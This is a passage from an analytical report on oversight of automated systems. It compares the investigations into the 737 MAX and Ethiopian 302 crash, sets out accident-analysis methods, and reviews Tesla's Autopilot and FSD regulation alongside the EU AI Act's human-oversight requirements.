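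The agencies interpret this sequence differently. The table uses BEA's *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines* and the long extracts from the Ethiopian and American texts in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*.

| Issue | NTSB and BEA | EAIB |
|---|---|---|
| Stall warning | The crew should have disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle from memory. The captain kept trying to engage the autopilot | Boeing's stall exercises began with the autopilot on and the autothrottle already off, and none covered a warning during departure |
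| Messages that airspeed and altitude readings disagreed | They must have appeared, and the pilots never mentioned them | If they appeared, the pilots may have been looking elsewhere |
| Thrust | The crew let the speed become excessive, which made the control forces unmanageable | The autothrottle failed to reduce thrust and gave no warning |
| Electric trim | Boeing's bulletin after the Lion Air crash explained that it could relieve the forces before cutout | The bulletin put this in a note that did not match the checklist or the training |
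| Preparation | The airline sent out the bulletin electronically without checking that pilots had understood it | The bulletin did not mention that MCAS needs the flaps up |

The investigators also disagree about why the sensor failed. The EAIB suspected an electrical defect from the factory. The NTSB and BEA concluded that a bird had probably broken off the vane, and they have the better evidence. The sensor's manufacturer found that the recorded data matched earlier bird strikes but did not match any internal failure. The EAIB found no bird remains, but it searched eight days after the crash and did not check the taxiway below the point where the sensor failed.

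Each of the main parties had an interest in which cause was assigned. The Ethiopian state owns the airline, and Boeing, like the NTSB, is American. The French BEA's criticism is harder to dismiss as self-interested, since France is a home of Airbus, Boeing's main rival. The EAIB also weakened its own case by altering the cockpit voice transcript that the whole team had agreed on. According to the NTSB, quoted in Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, the published version leaves out key statements about the crew's performance.

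### Should the crew have recovered?

The NTSB maintained that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have saved the aircraft. From the recorded figures, this seems to have been physically possible, at least until the crew used the cutout switches. The captain held the trim switch for 9 seconds, which raised the trim by 1.9 units, or 0.21 units a second, but left the aircraft 2.7 units out of trim. At the same rate, another 13 seconds on the switch would have corrected that, and MCAS could not have lowered the trim while he held it.

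After cutout, recovery was much harder. The manual wheel takes 15 turns to move the stabiliser by one unit, so the crew needed about 40 turns. Investigators tried turning the wheel in a simulator and on a test rig while a pilot pulled on the column. They found even one turn extremely difficult at 340 knots. Turning it was also very hard at 220 knots, so the EAIB concluded that speed was not the problem. The tests support only the weaker conclusion that slowing down would not have made the wheel easy to turn.

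Whether a crew could have recovered and whether a designer could rely on crews to recover are separate questions. Pilots normally press the trim switch for 2 or 3 seconds at a time, but the crew of flight 302 needed to hold it for about 22. Crews who re-enacted the flight in Boeing's engineering simulator said it felt instinctive to trim for as long as necessary, but they knew they were there to study the accident. The captain of flight 302 had a shaking control column, a speed display that marked his airspeed as dangerously low while the number kept rising, and a voice warning him not to sink.

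Three crews are known to have faced a false MCAS activation of this kind, and one of them landed safely. If an average crew had a 99 per cent chance of recovering, at least two crews would fail in about one of every 3,400 groups of three. At 90 per cent, this would happen in about one of every 36. The record is therefore strong evidence against near-perfect recovery, although three flights are compatible with any success rate from about 1 to 90 per cent. The count may also miss other safe recoveries. Investigators had a reason to study the safe Lion Air flight because the same aircraft crashed the next day.

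Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and counter a false activation of MCAS. If too many ordinary crews would fail to do so, the design was unsafe, even if a better response from this crew would have saved the aircraft. That justifies the EAIB's emphasis on MCAS, but not calling the whole event "unrecoverable". The NTSB agreed in principle, writing that protection built into a design "must adequately account for expected human behavior".

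The crew's performance still deserved proper study, because airlines can improve training and pilots will meet other failures. The EAIB addressed six of its eight final recommendations to Boeing or the FAA. In the other two, it asked Ethiopia's aviation authority to send rescuers faster and the airline to follow up its own questions to manufacturers. It did not ask the airline to change how it trains pilots or checks that they have understood a safety bulletin. Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor whose sister died on the flight, feared that discussing the pilots and the bird would distract people from Boeing's design. His fear about public opinion is reasonable, but omitting those factors also gave the airline little to correct.

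### One tank overflow, explained twice

Investigators who agree on the facts can still assign different causes if they use different methods. In an invented case, a 100-cubic-metre tank contains 40 cubic metres when an operator starts a pump that adds 30 an hour. After an hour the level gauge sticks at 70. An automatic cut-off should stop the pump at 90, but it uses the same gauge. When the tank actually reaches 95, a separate float switch sounds an alarm. The operator sees 70 on the screen and silences the alarm. Ten minutes later the tank overflows.

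A chain-of-events account lists these facts in order: the gauge stuck, the cut-off did not act, the alarm sounded, the operator silenced it and the tank overflowed. An investigator then looks for an event that, had it gone differently, would have prevented the overflow. The operator's action is the last such event and the most visible, so the investigator might give the probable cause as "the operator's failure to respond to a high-level alarm" and recommend retraining.

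Leveson's systems approach treats everyone and everything that controlled the tank as a controller, and asks why each action seemed right given the information available:

| Controller | Action | Information available | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic cut-off | Left the pump running | A reading of 70 | Stop the pump if it runs and the reading does not rise |
| Operator | Silenced the alarm | A reading of 70, and nine false alarms that month | Display the level calculated from pumping time |
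| Maintenance manager | Postponed repairing the float switch | A log that listed each false alarm as "cleared" | Flag any alarm that repeats |
| Designer | Connected the cut-off and the screen to one gauge | A specification that counted the alarm as the backup | Give the cut-off its own gauge |

The operator could have worked out from the pumping time that the tank was nearly full, but after nine false alarms the plant could not rely on an operator to do so. Retraining this operator would not change the screen that the next operator has to use. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) similarly contrasts explaining a surprise by an individual's substandard performance with explaining how the situation made sense to the people in it.

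The systems account has weaknesses too. The investigator still decides where to stop tracing causes, and could continue to the maintenance budget, the company's owners and the regulator. A long list of factors doesn't show which one to fix first. Investigators who ask why an action seemed right also assume that the person was trying to do the job. If the operator had silenced the alarm to go back to sleep, the answer would explain much less.

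### Looking for unsafe commands before an accident

Engineers can ask the same questions about a design that nobody has used yet. In the version called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), they list the losses to prevent, draw the controllers with their commands and feedback, and check each command for four ways of being unsafe. Thomas (2018), in *A systems-theoretic approach to analyze human-automation interactions*, sets these out, and they apply to the tank's "stop the pump" command as follows:

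| How a command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The tank is nearly full and the pump keeps running |
| Given when it causes harm | The pump stops while a boiler is relying on the tank for water |
| Given too early, too late or out of order | The pump stops after the overflow has begun |
| Ended too soon or applied too long | The stop signal lapses after a minute and the pump restarts |

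The engineers then look for circumstances that could produce each one. A controller might not send a stop command because the gauge reads 70 when the tank holds 95. By asking what else depends on that gauge, the engineers discover the shared sensor before it ever sticks.

Thomas and colleagues at MIT worked with General Motors on automated parking and extended the method to include the driver's mental model. One unsafe action they examined was a driver failing to brake when the computer does not react to an obstacle. Working on paper, they traced a possible cause to mode confusion, in which the driver briefly grabs the steering wheel, which switches the system off, but still believes it is on.

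In an older technique, failure modes and effects analysis, investigators consider each part in turn and work out what would happen if it broke. This would probably reveal the stuck gauge, but it is less suited to the parking problem, in which every part works.

Part of the evidence that the systems approach finds more comes from an analysis of the Asiana 214 accident. Thomas reports that the analysis produced 25 recommendations, most of which the NTSB had not made. They include finding out why pilots commonly skipped required callouts, and not blaming pilots for abandoned landings, so that they would feel free to practise flying by hand. Thomas names only a low-energy warning as appearing on both lists. This understates the overlap, because the NTSB also asked for better teaching of the autothrottle and a review of how the 777 controls speed.

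A longer list isn't necessarily better, since some items may not prevent any accidents. The analysts also presumably started with the NTSB's evidence. A fairer comparison would give separate teams the same design with a known flaw hidden from them, have each team use a different method, and count false leads as well as correct findings.

### The moral crumple zone

The public often blames the last person to touch the controls. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, a "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technological system, because people blame its failure on an operator who had only limited control over it.

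Elish's main examples are Air France 447 and Three Mile Island. One Associated Press report on Three Mile Island carried the headline "Human Error Cited in 3-Mile Accident" and mentioned the poorly designed control room only at the end. Even the President's Commission, which criticised the whole industry's attitudes, wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. But managers had kept the reactor running for weeks despite repeated trouble with clogged filters. Somebody had also left valves shut after a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this.

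Two well-known accidents can illustrate this pattern but can't show how common it is. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 is a counterexample, since both the official probable cause and the civil settlement assigned all responsibility to the manufacturer and none to the pilots.

The argument is also weaker when operators create the danger themselves. The Ford driver in Philadelphia was drunk and speeding, and her limited control over BlueCruise doesn't excuse that. But her conduct doesn't reduce the designers' responsibility for the monitoring system.

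One way to separate the cases is to ask whether a typical sober, trained person in the operator's place would quite likely have had the same accident. If so, punishing the operator will do little to prevent the next one. The San Antonio driver, who kept glancing at a navigation screen, is close to that typical person, and the NTSB named overreliance on automation in its account of both Ford crashes. The test works less well for Elish's opening example, the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its safety driver was there only to watch and take over, so any judgment of her depends heavily on whether she was watching.

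### Reviews across many accidents

A single investigation can't show whether a problem is widespread, so researchers also compare many. An FAA advisory committee and an industry safety team jointly commissioned the best-known review of cockpit automation, *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013). The working group's members came from the FAA, aircraft manufacturers, airlines, a pilots' union and universities, and included Woods and Sarter. The group produced 29 findings and 18 recommendations on equipment, training, procedures and air traffic control. It also credited automated systems with contributing significantly to aviation's safety record, and examined how pilots both reduce risk and add to it.

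The group combined three kinds of data because each is incomplete. Accident reports cover only flights that ended badly. Incident reports cover only problems that crews noticed and chose to describe, and the group's keyword search could miss reports that used other words. In line operations safety audits, observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights. Only these audits record errors on flights where nothing went wrong, though pilots may behave differently when observed.

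A review for NASA by the US transport department's Volpe Center covered 37 accidents in aviation, other vehicles and process control. The researchers chose accidents that involved people's interaction with automation, so the review can show how such interactions fail but not what share of all accidents they cause.

In *The Automation-by-Expertise-by-Training Interaction*, Strauch (2017) compared transport accidents across a 30-year interval and found operators making identical automation-related errors. Strauch attributes these errors to automated systems with more functions than operators need, interfaces that can hide what the system is doing, and training programmes too short to make anyone an expert. Operators have to learn what training leaves out on the job, and many never do. Airline training managers had described the same reliance on learning on the job to Woods and Sarter in the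 1990s.

These errors have recurred over 30 years, so the industry has not eliminated them, but they may have become rarer per flight. The number of flights has grown greatly, and an error that became five times rarer per flight while traffic grew fivefold would cause just as many accidents.

The reviews also need a comparison with safe flights. Suppose automation surprises preceded 30 per cent of accidents. If they also occurred on 30 per cent of safe flights, they would be no more common on flights that ended in accidents. If they occurred on 1.5 per cent of safe flights, about the rate the Dutch survey implies for a pilot making 200 flights a year, they would be 20 times as common on accident flights. That difference would still not prove that the surprises caused the accidents, because bad weather or a technical fault could make both more likely.

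Any count of causes also depends on how investigators assigned them. A commonly quoted figure is that human error causes about 80 per cent of aviation accidents. The invented tank overflow would count as human error if its investigator stopped at the silenced alarm, but as a design fault if the investigator went on to the shared gauge.

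## What regulators have required, and whether it worked

A regulator can examine an automated control system before anyone uses it, as aviation authorities do with aircraft. It can let manufacturers certify their own products, then seek a correction if people get hurt, as the United States does with cars. It can also require that a person oversee the system, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk AI. For each approach, the questions are whether it changes the design, whether anyone measures the result, and how long it takes.

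### How a hazard rating sets the tests

Engineers certifying an aircraft can't examine every possible failure in equal depth, so they first rate how much harm each one would do. The usual scale has four classes:

| Class | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
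| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few deaths | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion, and no single fault may cause it |

The rating also determines how much evidence the manufacturer must supply. For the two worst classes, engineers normally trace the combinations of faults that could produce the failure and calculate its probability. A less detailed analysis can be enough for a "major" failure.

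Boeing rated a false MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". It assumed that a pilot would notice the nose dropping and counter it within about 3 seconds. A second activation would then be no worse than the first, because the pilot would already have returned the stabiliser to its starting position. Boeing therefore saw no need to test repeated activations without the pilot resetting the stabiliser in between.

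The reasoning was circular because the mild rating assumed that pilots would react quickly, and it also meant that nobody had to run the tests that could have shown slow reactions. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator sessions had also left out the sensor fault. The sessions reproduced the stabiliser's movement, but not the shaking control column or disagreeing instruments that could have distracted the test pilots.

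At low speed, MCAS moved the stabiliser about 0.8 degrees in 3 seconds, so a pilot who took 10 seconds to react had three times as much movement to reverse as one who took 3. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to react in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic".

One slow response was a good reason to investigate how ordinary crews behave, although it couldn't establish that by itself. A "catastrophic" rating would have changed the design, because MCAS could not have relied on a single sensor.

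### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA delegates such work because it has too few specialists to check everything itself and because the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. But those engineers depend on the manufacturer for pay and promotion.

The House staff blamed the crashes partly on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which they thought had grown too close to the company it regulated. They also found that Boeing's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it. However, a special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound and that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process.

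Both conclusions can be right, since a carefully followed process can still let a dangerous design through. The House staff argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the rules were at fault. Less delegation might not have prevented the crashes. Indonesia's investigators found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots agreed with industry guidelines, so an FAA engineer applying the same guidelines could easily have accepted those assumptions.

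### What changed after the crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet, if left uncorrected, could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, even assuming that 99 crews in 100 would react correctly. The FAA still let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash came four months after the first.

The review that followed the grounding was far more thorough. The FAA spent more than 60,000 hours on it and analysed over 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests. The review also found a problem that had played no part in either crash. An extremely rare failure of the flight control computers could make the stabiliser run away, and the crew would have to intervene quickly. Boeing added a monitor that compares the computers and shuts down a false command, so that safety no longer depends on how quickly the pilot reacts.

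Some changes went beyond the software. Boeing revised or added eight emergency procedures. The manufacturer of the angle-of-attack sensor added an independent final check to its repair manual. This check should catch an error like the 21-degree one on the Lion Air aircraft.

Those measures applied to one aircraft type, but in September 2019 the NTSB had made seven recommendations with a wider reach. It asked the FAA to have manufacturers reconsider every safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to take account of all the alerts a crew might face at once. It also asked for a tested method for checking such assumptions, developed with human factors experts, and for displays that help crews identify the most important alert.

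Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical systems to the FAA, gives the FAA a say over which employees act on its behalf, and forbids managers to put pressure on them. Several parts have since taken effect:

| Measure | What has happened |
|---|---|
| Expert review of Boeing's safety culture | The panel reported in February 2024, with 53 recommendations. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff |
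| Formal safety management at manufacturers | The FAA issued the rule in April 2024 and gave manufacturers about three years to comply |
| Modern crew alerting on new airliners | Congress lifted the deadline for two unfinished 737 MAX versions in 2022, on condition that Boeing add a further source of angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false stall warnings |

In August 2024 the FAA adopted a new rule on system safety assessments, which applies the hazard classes more consistently across an aircraft's systems and treats hidden faults more strictly. The rule does not specify how to measure the reactions of ordinary crews, which was the weakness the NTSB had identified, so a manufacturer could meet the numerical requirements while relying on wrong assumptions about how pilots will react.

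The redesign of MCAS is the clearest success in this record. It is much harder to tell whether the wider reforms have made certification safer. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 because workers at Boeing had not refitted its bolts, and the NTSB again criticised both the company and the FAA's oversight. That was a manufacturing fault, so it provides little evidence about hazard ratings, but it suggests that a new law had not quickly changed the relationship between Boeing and the FAA.

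### Tesla's recall of two million cars

An American carmaker does not need the government's approval before it sells a car. Tesla itself certified that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met federal standards, and began a commercial service with the car in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, opened an audit of that certification the same day, according to its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

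NHTSA's main power is to investigate defects and press for a recall. In August 2021, it opened an inquiry into Autopilot, Tesla's partial driving automation, after 11 crashes involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with the system on. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. The agency set aside 377 because another driver was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or the facts were unclear.

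In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path, and 14 people died. NHTSA could work out how long the hazard had been visible for 109 of these crashes. An attentive driver would have had at least 5 seconds to see it in 59 of them, including 19 in which the driver would have had at least 10 seconds. Most drivers braked in the last second or not at all.

Another 111 crashes look like mode confusion. The driver had turned the wheel hard enough to switch off the automatic steering, apparently by accident, but the cruise control stayed on, so the car held its speed with nobody steering. NHTSA examined 55 of these crashes closely, and 43 of them came within 5 seconds of the override.

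NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak for the amount of driving it took over. In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all those it had built for the US market with automatic steering. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), Tesla accepted that its controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but said it did not agree with the agency's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the inquiry.

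The remedy was a software update with five parts:

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Steering by hand switches off automatic steering but leaves cruise control on | An optional setting that switches both off together |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic lights and signs |
| Drivers stop watching as soon as they switch it on | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
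| Drivers keep ignoring warnings | A one-week suspension from Autopilot |
| Warnings are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen in two models |

### Did the recall reduce crashes?

Four months later, NHTSA began checking whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) objects that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. That part, a setting meant to prevent mode confusion, was off by default in cars already on the road, and testers could change it while driving. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) adds that with the cabin camera covered, testers found no change in when the warnings began after the update.

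The agency had also found 20 crashes of the kinds it had investigated, all in cars with the new software, so the remedy did not prevent every crash. That was fewer than 5 a month over four and a half months, compared with the 216 crashes of the same three kinds that NHTSA had counted in the year to August 2023, or about 17 a month. This does not establish that the recall reduced crashes, because the later count was preliminary, covered only updated cars and did not account for how far people had driven them.

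NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven each week with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the update. A crash rate for each group would come close to showing whether the update worked, although owners who install updates late may also drive differently. No such comparison has appeared. The timeline of inquiries in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) runs to mid-October 2026 and lists no outcome for NHTSA's check of the update.

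The recall has reached 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 per cent of those affected, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This is an impressive figure for a recall, but it measures delivery, not whether the recall worked.

The result of a different Tesla recall was easier to see. Complaints about failing power steering fell after a software update, and NHTSA then closed its inquiry, according to The EV Report's *NHTSA closes Tesla power steering investigation*. Drivers notice and report heavy steering, but they are much less likely to report that they have stopped watching the road.

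Tesla has argued that its cars are safer with Autopilot on. For late 2022 it reported one crash per 4.85 million miles with Autopilot and one per 1.4 million without, according to EV inFocus' *Timetable for more affordable Tesla slips further*. But people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile with or without it. NHTSA also notes that Tesla largely receives data only on crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, and that airbags deploy in 18 per cent of police-reported crashes.

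### The inquiries into Full Self-Driving

Two further inquiries concern Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also works on city streets. NHTSA opened the first in October 2024 after four crashes in glare, fog or dust. FSD relies on cameras, and Tesla built in a function to detect when visibility is too poor for them. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the function failed to detect the poor visibility or warned the driver only just before impact.

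Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and a day after reporting it to NHTSA. The update might have affected three of the nine crashes, according to Tesla's analysis. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so there may have been more.

In March 2026 NHTSA moved the inquiry to its more serious stage, engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million cars and can lead to a recall. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July, asked why Tesla had changed the poor-visibility alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. It also asked whether public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had overstated what FSD could do. When one driver asked about texting while using FSD, Musk had said it was possible "depending on context of surrounding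 traffic".

Tesla had until 12 August to reply. Failing to answer carries a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, capped at about $139 million. At the full daily rate, a single violation would take almost 14 years to reach that cap.

The second inquiry, opened in October 2025, concerns cars that broke traffic laws with FSD on. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes or fires and 23 injuries. Some cars moved into oncoming lanes, and others drove through red lights. Several of the red-light cases happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since made a correction. NHTSA is asking whether a driver has time to supervise a manoeuvre that comes without warning. When a car stops at a red light and then sets off, the driver has perhaps a second or two to work out what is happening.

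By December 2025 the agency was examining 62 complaints. It gave Tesla five more weeks, until 23 February 2026, to answer its questions (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers that the car can't drive itself and that they must be ready to take over. This is true and matters in court, but it is a weaker answer to a regulator, whose task is to reduce crashes among drivers as they actually behave.

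Digital Trends' timeline shows no recall or closing decision in either inquiry. Outsiders can't easily judge the progress. Nearly all of the 55 documents then on file in the visibility case were redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

Crashes like those that prompted the first inquiry still happen. On 13 October 2026 a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends reported that investigators had not confirmed his account from the car's data.

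### Rules that require a human supervisor

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more general. It requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it is behaving oddly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system in a safe state. The company must also help that person stay aware of the temptation to trust the system too much.

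Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to support them, and to monitor how the system works in practice.

These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set a start date of August 2026 for most high-risk uses, including safety components that use AI in electricity supply or road traffic management. An amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date is now 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft are largely outside Article 14. EU lawmakers only have to take its requirements into account when they write later rules for those industries.

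Those industries have rules of their own at various stages:

| Field | Rule | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, EU | Approval before sale | The Dutch regulator provisionally approved FSD (Supervised) in April 2026. An EU-wide vote was due in December at the earliest |
| Cars, China | National standard for higher levels of automation, in force from July 2027 | Safety processes at the manufacturer and tests by outside organisations |
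| Cars, Britain | Automated Vehicles Act 2024, not yet fully in force | A company answers for how an approved self-driving car drives, in place of the person in the driving seat |
| Machinery, EU | Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027 | A supervisor must be able to stop autonomous mobile machines remotely |
| Aviation, EU | EASA's proposal of November 2025 | Evidence that AI is trustworthy, for systems that assist people or work with them |

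The British law differs from the others because it removes the duty to supervise once a car has passed its tests. That is consistent with the finding by Bainbridge and later researchers that people are poor at monitoring reliable machines.

### Does a required supervisor help?

Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a supervisor must catch. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and warn that a badly designed arrangement can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) make a similar argument in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* about organisations that keep a human reviewer in name after the reviewer has lost the time, evidence or authority to disagree, but they offer no new data on how common this is.

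The experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues give a more precise picture. Combining people with AI tended to help where people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt where the AI was better. A supervisor can therefore become a liability as the system improves. Suppose a supervisor stops 80 per cent of a system's bad actions, but also wrongly stops 1 per cent of its good ones:

| Per 100,000 actions | System wrong once in 1,000 | System wrong once in 10,000 |
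|---|---|---|
| Bad actions | 100 | 10 |
| Bad actions stopped | 80 | 8 |
| Good actions wrongly stopped | 999 | 1,000 |

With the less accurate system, supervision reduces harm overall if a wrong intervention does less than about 8 per cent as much damage as a missed error. With the more accurate system, the threshold is 0.8 per cent. Supervising a cooling plant is nearly always worthwhile, because an operator who needlessly hands it back to its old rules wastes only a little energy. A driver who brakes hard on a motorway for no reason, however, may cause a crash.

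The Tesla crashes show that many supervisors failed, but not how often supervision works, because nobody files a report when a driver brakes in time. A fair test would be to plant known errors in a simulator or a supervised trial, then count the errors that ordinary operators catch and the false alarms they raise. Regulators could ask for this test before they accept a human supervisor as a safeguard, and Boeing's 3-second assumption would have been a good first candidate.

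### The three approaches compared

| | Approval before use | Correction after harm | Duty of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it change the design? | Yes. MCAS lost its dependence on one sensor and on quick pilots | Somewhat. Tesla added warnings and suspensions, and left one change optional | It should, since designers must provide a way to understand and stop the system |
| Does anyone measure the result? | Extensively before approval, but accidents are too rare to show much afterwards | NHTSA asked for the right data but has published no crash rates | No required measure of how many errors people catch |
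| How long does it take? | 20 months to correct one grounded aircraft, and over three and a half years from the reform law to the new safety assessment rule | 28 months from inquiry to recall, then quick delivery by software | Over six and a half years from the first proposal in 2021 to the first high-risk duties |

Approval has the best record of changing designs, mainly because manufacturers can't sell a product until the regulator agrees. Tesla's product names are a small example. NHTSA criticised "Autopilot" as misleading in 2024 but had little power to change it. In Europe, where Tesla needed approval for FSD, the company offered to call it "Tesla Assisted Driving" after Germany's transport ministry objected.

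### The cost of waiting

The case against heavier rules is that they delay automation that would save lives. At the crash rates Waymo reports, human drivers would have about 310 more crashes with injuries than its cars over 100 million miles. If an extra year of approval work kept its cars from driving that far, those injuries would result from the rule, even though no one would trace them to it.

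Strict approval can also push manufacturers towards worse designs. The 737 MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Boeing had strong reasons to build a derivative, because it needed less new certification and airlines' existing 737 pilots could fly it without simulator training. MCAS helped an old design meet modern rules. A process that made new designs easier to approve might have produced a better aircraft.

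Both arguments deserve weight, but the first assumes that the new system is safer, which someone has to establish. Waymo's record supports that assumption on city streets, but not around freeway closures. The American insurers' research group found no reduction in crashes from partial automation, so delaying it would probably do little harm. Crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people within two years of the aircraft entering service. A test of ordinary crews with a faulty sensor might have exposed the problem in a few weeks.

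Approving systems in stages would reduce the delay while still giving regulators evidence. A regulator can first allow a system where mistakes do the least damage, require the operator to report both miles and crashes, and extend permission as that data accumulates. California already limits Waymo's driverless cars to city streets. The FAA could similarly check assumptions about pilots against recordings from ordinary flights during an aircraft's first years in service, and reopen the hazard rating if crews prove slower than the manufacturer expected.
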